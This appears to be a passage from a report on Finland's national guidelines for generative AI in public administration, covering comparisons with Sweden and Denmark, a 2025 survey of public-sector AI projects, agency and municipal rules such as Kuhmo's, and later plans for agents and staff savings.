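Denmark and Sweden both published national rules in January 2025, a month before Finland. Denmark's digital ministry issued five rules. The Swedish Government assigned its guidelines in July 2024 to the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) and the Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which involved universities, suppliers, trade unions and employers. Sweden's guidelines are closer to Finland's in purpose. According to IMY's *National guidelines for generative AI in public administration are launched* (2025), they should help public bodies use generative AI in a safe, ethical and efficient way. The assignment required the guidelines to be based on current regulations, according to its entry in the OECD database, so Sweden, like Finland, was explaining existing law to its officials. The main difference is who handled data protection. Sweden gave that part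 to IMY, the authority that supervises it, and IMY's *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI* (2025), dated 5 February, has 30 pages on the GDPR alone. Finnish officials got a much simpler rule from a ministry. It is quicker to apply, but officials still have to ask their employer whether they may put an unfinished draft into an approved tool.

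## How the guidelines have worked in practice

The best account of officials working under the guidelines comes from the Ministry of Finance, which issued them. In its October 2025 memo to Parliament's Committee for the Future, the ministry's budget department said that generative AI had proved awkward for estimating the effects of changes in the law. The memo gives no figures or project names, but the ministry was promoting AI as a way to raise productivity, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

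### The budget department's experience

Estimating the effects of a law takes several steps. To estimate how a cut in unemployment benefit would affect employment, for example, an official might find research on earlier cuts, apply the results to data on the people affected, and write up the estimate for ministers and Parliament. The department's complaints concern all of these steps.

It believed the tools' training data left out scientific research, partly for copyright reasons, although such estimates rely heavily on research. The guidelines did not allow the restricted employment datasets to be used, and officials had to know a tool's source material because of the risk of hallucination.

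The department got good results with programming and calculation problems, translation and summaries. It did not explain why these tasks went better than others, but it is probably because officials can check most of this work easily. They can test code on a case whose answer they know and compare a translation with the original. They can also describe a programming problem using made-up data, then run the finished code on the real data in a secure environment, so that no restricted data goes to the AI service. Summaries fit this explanation less well because omissions are hard to spot.

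Checking reduces the time a chatbot saves on the estimates themselves. Suppose an estimate takes six hours, four for finding and reading research and two for writing. A chatbot can write the text in a minute, but the official still has to read the research to vouch for it, so she saves two hours at most. If the draft contains a figure whose source she doesn't recognize, looking for it may take up those two hours.

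The department had not widely used generative AI for the descriptive parts of the budget proposal either. It expected use to grow as the Government gained experience and as practices and guidance became more precise. It saw more promise for this work in software trained on tailored material than in general tools such as Copilot.

The State Treasury took a similar view of chatbots in *Tekoälypaneelikeskustelu*, a set of slides for a panel discussion in May 2025. The slides adapt a scheme by Saku Airosmaa of the Tax Administration. According to the slides, chatbots make office work more productive, but organisations find it hard to quantify the gain and turn it into savings. Automatic transcription is easier to assess because the benefit depends on the volume of work.

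### What better tools could change

Newer models may hallucinate less, but the most capable model is not necessarily the safest to rely on. A model that answers more questions correctly may also answer more often when it lacks the information to do so reliably, and an official usually cannot tell these answers from reliable ones.

Tools can also link each statement to its source passage, as HyvAI did in 2024. This makes checking faster, but officials remain responsible for the result.

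The department's complaint about research literature, which it presented as its understanding rather than as fact, was probably too pessimistic. Much research is free to read online, and a tool with a search function can fetch papers that were never in its training data. Copyright and licence terms still restrict what officials may do with paywalled articles.

Better models would not be enough to let officials use AI on the employment data. They would also need an AI tool inside an environment cleared for such data, a permit that covers this use and, on the reading of the cloud policy given earlier, a decision by management. Even without AI the data are hard to use. A Ministry of Finance paper published on 7 October describes public data as scattered and available only through case-by-case arrangements. Sovala and Vertanen (2026), writing for Statistics Finland, discussed the paper the next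 day in *Kommentti VM:n virkamiespuheenvuoroon*. They want existing data put to much better use, which is also in their agency's interest.

### The survey of early 2025

The cooperation group's survey of generative AI projects was open from 22 January to 19 February 2025. It closed eight days before the guidelines came out, so it is a baseline and cannot measure their effect. Yamaguchi reports that 54 organisations described 129 projects, of which 126 appear in the published results. Agencies submitted 61 projects, municipalities 39 and ministries four. The group did not survey the wellbeing services counties or the education sector.

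The share of organisations with internal policies on generative AI was already 87 per cent, up from 52 per cent in the 2024 survey. Neither figure describes the whole public sector, because the two surveys went to different groups and organisations with a project to report are more likely to have a policy. Many of the organisations most active in AI had evidently written their own rules before the ministry offered any.

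The answers about data bear most directly on the guidelines. Respondents could choose more than one kind of information:

| Information used | Projects |
|---|---|
| Public | 78 |
| Internal or non-public | 61 |
| Personal data | 32 |
| Confidential | 29 |
| Sensitive personal data | 13 |
| Otherwise restricted | 8 |
| Security-classified | 6 |
| Not yet known | 9 |

Some teams removed personal details before using the material, so these figures do not show how much restricted information reached a model. But a literal ban on entering non-public information would have affected nearly half of the projects. Yamaguchi concluded that public bodies have a significant need to process such information with AI.

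The most common uses were summaries, conclusions and meeting notes (55 projects), chatbots and virtual assistants (51), and data analysis and visualisation (42). Most of the tools were for the organisations' own staff. Only 11 projects were in production, and 52 were trials not intended for production.

OpenAI's models dominated, often through Microsoft's Copilot or its Azure cloud service, because Finnish public bodies already use Microsoft products widely. Respondents named 37 models, most of them only once or twice. Some did not know what technology was inside the services they had bought, which would make it hard for them to explain where an answer came from.

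Most projects were cheap, although the figures are uncertain. Yamaguchi gives the median cost as €1,500 in one place and €3,600 in another, and as €12,500 excluding projects with zero cost and the most expensive ones. The mean was much higher, at €186,263, because a few organisations reported very large sums, some of which included spending unrelated to generative AI.

Respondents most often named better skills and understanding as a benefit, followed by safer use of the tools. They also mentioned saving time, especially when searching for internal instructions. Some customer service teams had saved time with software that sorted and forwarded incoming messages. But only 37 projects had finished, and Yamaguchi warns that many of the reported benefits were forecasts.

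The main difficulties were security and shortages of money, working time and skilled staff. Hallucination was also common. Of the 89 projects that answered, 44 (49 per cent) confirmed that their model hallucinated, and 33 did not know yet. The headline figure of 78.6 per cent is misleading because it excludes those 33. Projects usually dealt with hallucination by having a person check the output, which respondents considered acceptable only for internal tools.

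### How public bodies wrote their own rules

Public bodies could also start from the national checklists for AI users on Suomi.fi, which date from June 2024, eight months before the guidelines. The checklists were made with working groups of the government information security network VAHTI. According to Suomi.fi, each organisation must review the checklists and adapt them to its own work and the relevant law before using them.

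On 23 June 2025, the Ministry of Finance added a guide for organisations, *Making the most of AI in Finnish central government*. The guide has 13 authors. Two of them, Hotti and Mäki, also wrote a State Treasury publication that came out four days later and supports the guide's chapter on AI governance.

The State Treasury's model shows what such governance involves. As Hotti and Mäki describe it, a new system goes through several steps:

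1. The service's owner records the system, describes its purpose, determines its risk class under the AI Act and lists the resulting duties.
2. The agency assesses data protection and information security.
3. A board acting for the IT management group decides whether to permit the system.
4. The owner and the team that runs the technical platform arrange how to monitor it in use.

A VAHTI working group produced seven tools for mapping and assessing AI systems. The State Treasury does not use the tool for assessing effects on fundamental rights, because it has concluded that none of its systems are high-risk. If it has misclassified a system, that system would miss this assessment.

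Hotti and Mäki cite the guidelines on one point of risk classification, but the procedure draws much more on the AI Act and VAHTI's forms. It was also largely untried. When the agency designed the model, it had only drawn a diagram of how staff would use the forms, and it expected to learn from real cases how useful the forms were.

All this material was already available when the town board of Kuhmo, in the Kainuu region, approved *Tekoälyohjeistus* (2025), the town's AI instructions, on 17 December 2025. The instructions list the ministry's guidelines first among their reference texts, ahead of the VAHTI checklists. They also set similar rules, under which staff must keep personal data and non-public material out of AI services and check everything that a tool produces. Although the instructions cite the guidelines, Kuhmo could have taken much of this from the law.

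Kuhmo uses a traffic-light list for AI tools. Copilot in Teams is green, and the Chinese service DeepSeek is red. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and most other tools are yellow, which means staff need a decision from the town's management group. Yet the page for employees gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of approved tools, so someone who read only that page could easily break the rules.

The ban on non-public material causes the same problem in Kuhmo's guidelines as in the ministry's. Kuhmo states the ban without exceptions but also suggests using Copilot to summarise email threads and draft meeting notes, many of which will not be public. It forbids recording and automatic transcription in meetings about individual people's affairs. The town seems to have made an unwritten exception for its approved tool, whereas the State Treasury has a procedure for exceptions.

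Kuhmo's rule on openness departs further from the guidelines, which require officials to disclose their information sources. Kuhmo instead asks staff to label text when AI has produced a significant part of it, and offers a model sentence stating that an official prepared the memo with Copilot and checked it. Such a label doesn't identify sources, but Kuhmo does tell staff that AI is not a source of information, which implies that they must look for one elsewhere. It also advises them to avoid using AI to help make decisions about individuals' rights or duties.

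### From guidance to a savings target

The ministry does not appear to have revised the guidelines. Kuhmo still linked to the original in December 2025, and the minutes of seven cooperation group meetings between May 2025 and April 2026 record no plan to update them. The group discussed other matters instead. According to the ministry, members worried on 28 May 2025 about dependence on large suppliers and discussed modular systems and exit plans. They also welcomed draft strategic aims for AI in public administration, presented by Marita Risku, then the group's secretary-general.

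Under Kopponen, who took over in September 2025, the work became more ambitious. According to the Ministry of Finance, the group discussed a plan in November for an "AI transformation" of public administration in 2025–2028, starting with a theme group on agents and automation. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. A rule about what officials may "enter" into a service is hard to apply to them, because an agent with access to an official's files can send their contents to a model without anyone pasting them. Members recognised part of this problem in December, when the ministry's minutes described mapping the state's data as essential for agents to work in a controlled and secure way.

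In their comments on the plan, ministries also asked for solutions that would reach production and for ways to measure productivity, though members thought the plan's aims for measurement were ambitious given the resources. According to the Ministry of Finance, the Ministry of Justice reported in February 2026 that it had tried a bot for analysing reports by Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee and other large bodies of material, and considered it cost-effective. The committee's reports are public, so officials can check the bot's output against them much more easily than they can check the budget department's estimates.

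Agents were at an earlier stage. According to Ministry of Finance minutes, the ministry was preparing a publication on them in March 2026, with about 20 background writers. That spring the State Treasury and Microsoft held a contest for civil servants, described in *Valtionhallinnon digitaaliset työkaverit* (2026). The contest's agent category drew seven entries in almost six weeks, and the organisers were looking for ideas, not tested agents.

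In June 2026, the Government's ministerial committee on economic policy nevertheless decided to seek savings of about a fifth of public-sector staff costs within five years, MTV Uutiset reported. Levasma, the cooperation group's chair, pointed out that about the same share of employees would retire in that time. Niko Simola, chair of the trade union Pro, objected that AI was still rather error-prone and that public services had to be reliable.

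Teemu Roos, a computer science professor at the University of Helsinki, questioned the ministry's related estimate that productivity would rise by at least 20 per cent. He said in Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026) that studies had typically found gains of only a few per cent, mostly in private companies. Those studies probably measured weaker tools than those now available, so they may understate the possible gains. Official liability is a further limit, however capable the tools are. Karhumaa (2026) likewise reported in *Tekoälyltä odotetaan miljardiluokan hyötyjä julkiselle sektorille* that the ministry's plans for wide use would require answers to difficult questions about liability, data protection and legislation.

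Finland has been preparing legal amendments to allow more AI in public advisory services. *Our Comments on Finland's Plans to Expand the Use of AI*, from the research project TrustM, recommends measures including human oversight and keeping expertise within the public sector. Finnish supervision of the AI Act began in January 2026. The supervisors enforce the Act, not the guidelines, so they have little to do with an official who uses a chatbot to polish a memo, but they can now question an agency's decision to classify its own systems as low-risk. The working group on the Act's national implementation held its 32nd meeting that spring, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä* (2026).

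Coordination was also spreading beyond the Ministry of Finance. In April 2026 the cooperation group met Petri Myllymäki, the new national AI adviser, who supports all the ministries. According to the Ministry of Finance, members at the meeting also discussed an investment programme that would favour projects that demonstrably raise productivity and could be adopted more widely. The group's term ended at the end of September, and the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension or a successor.
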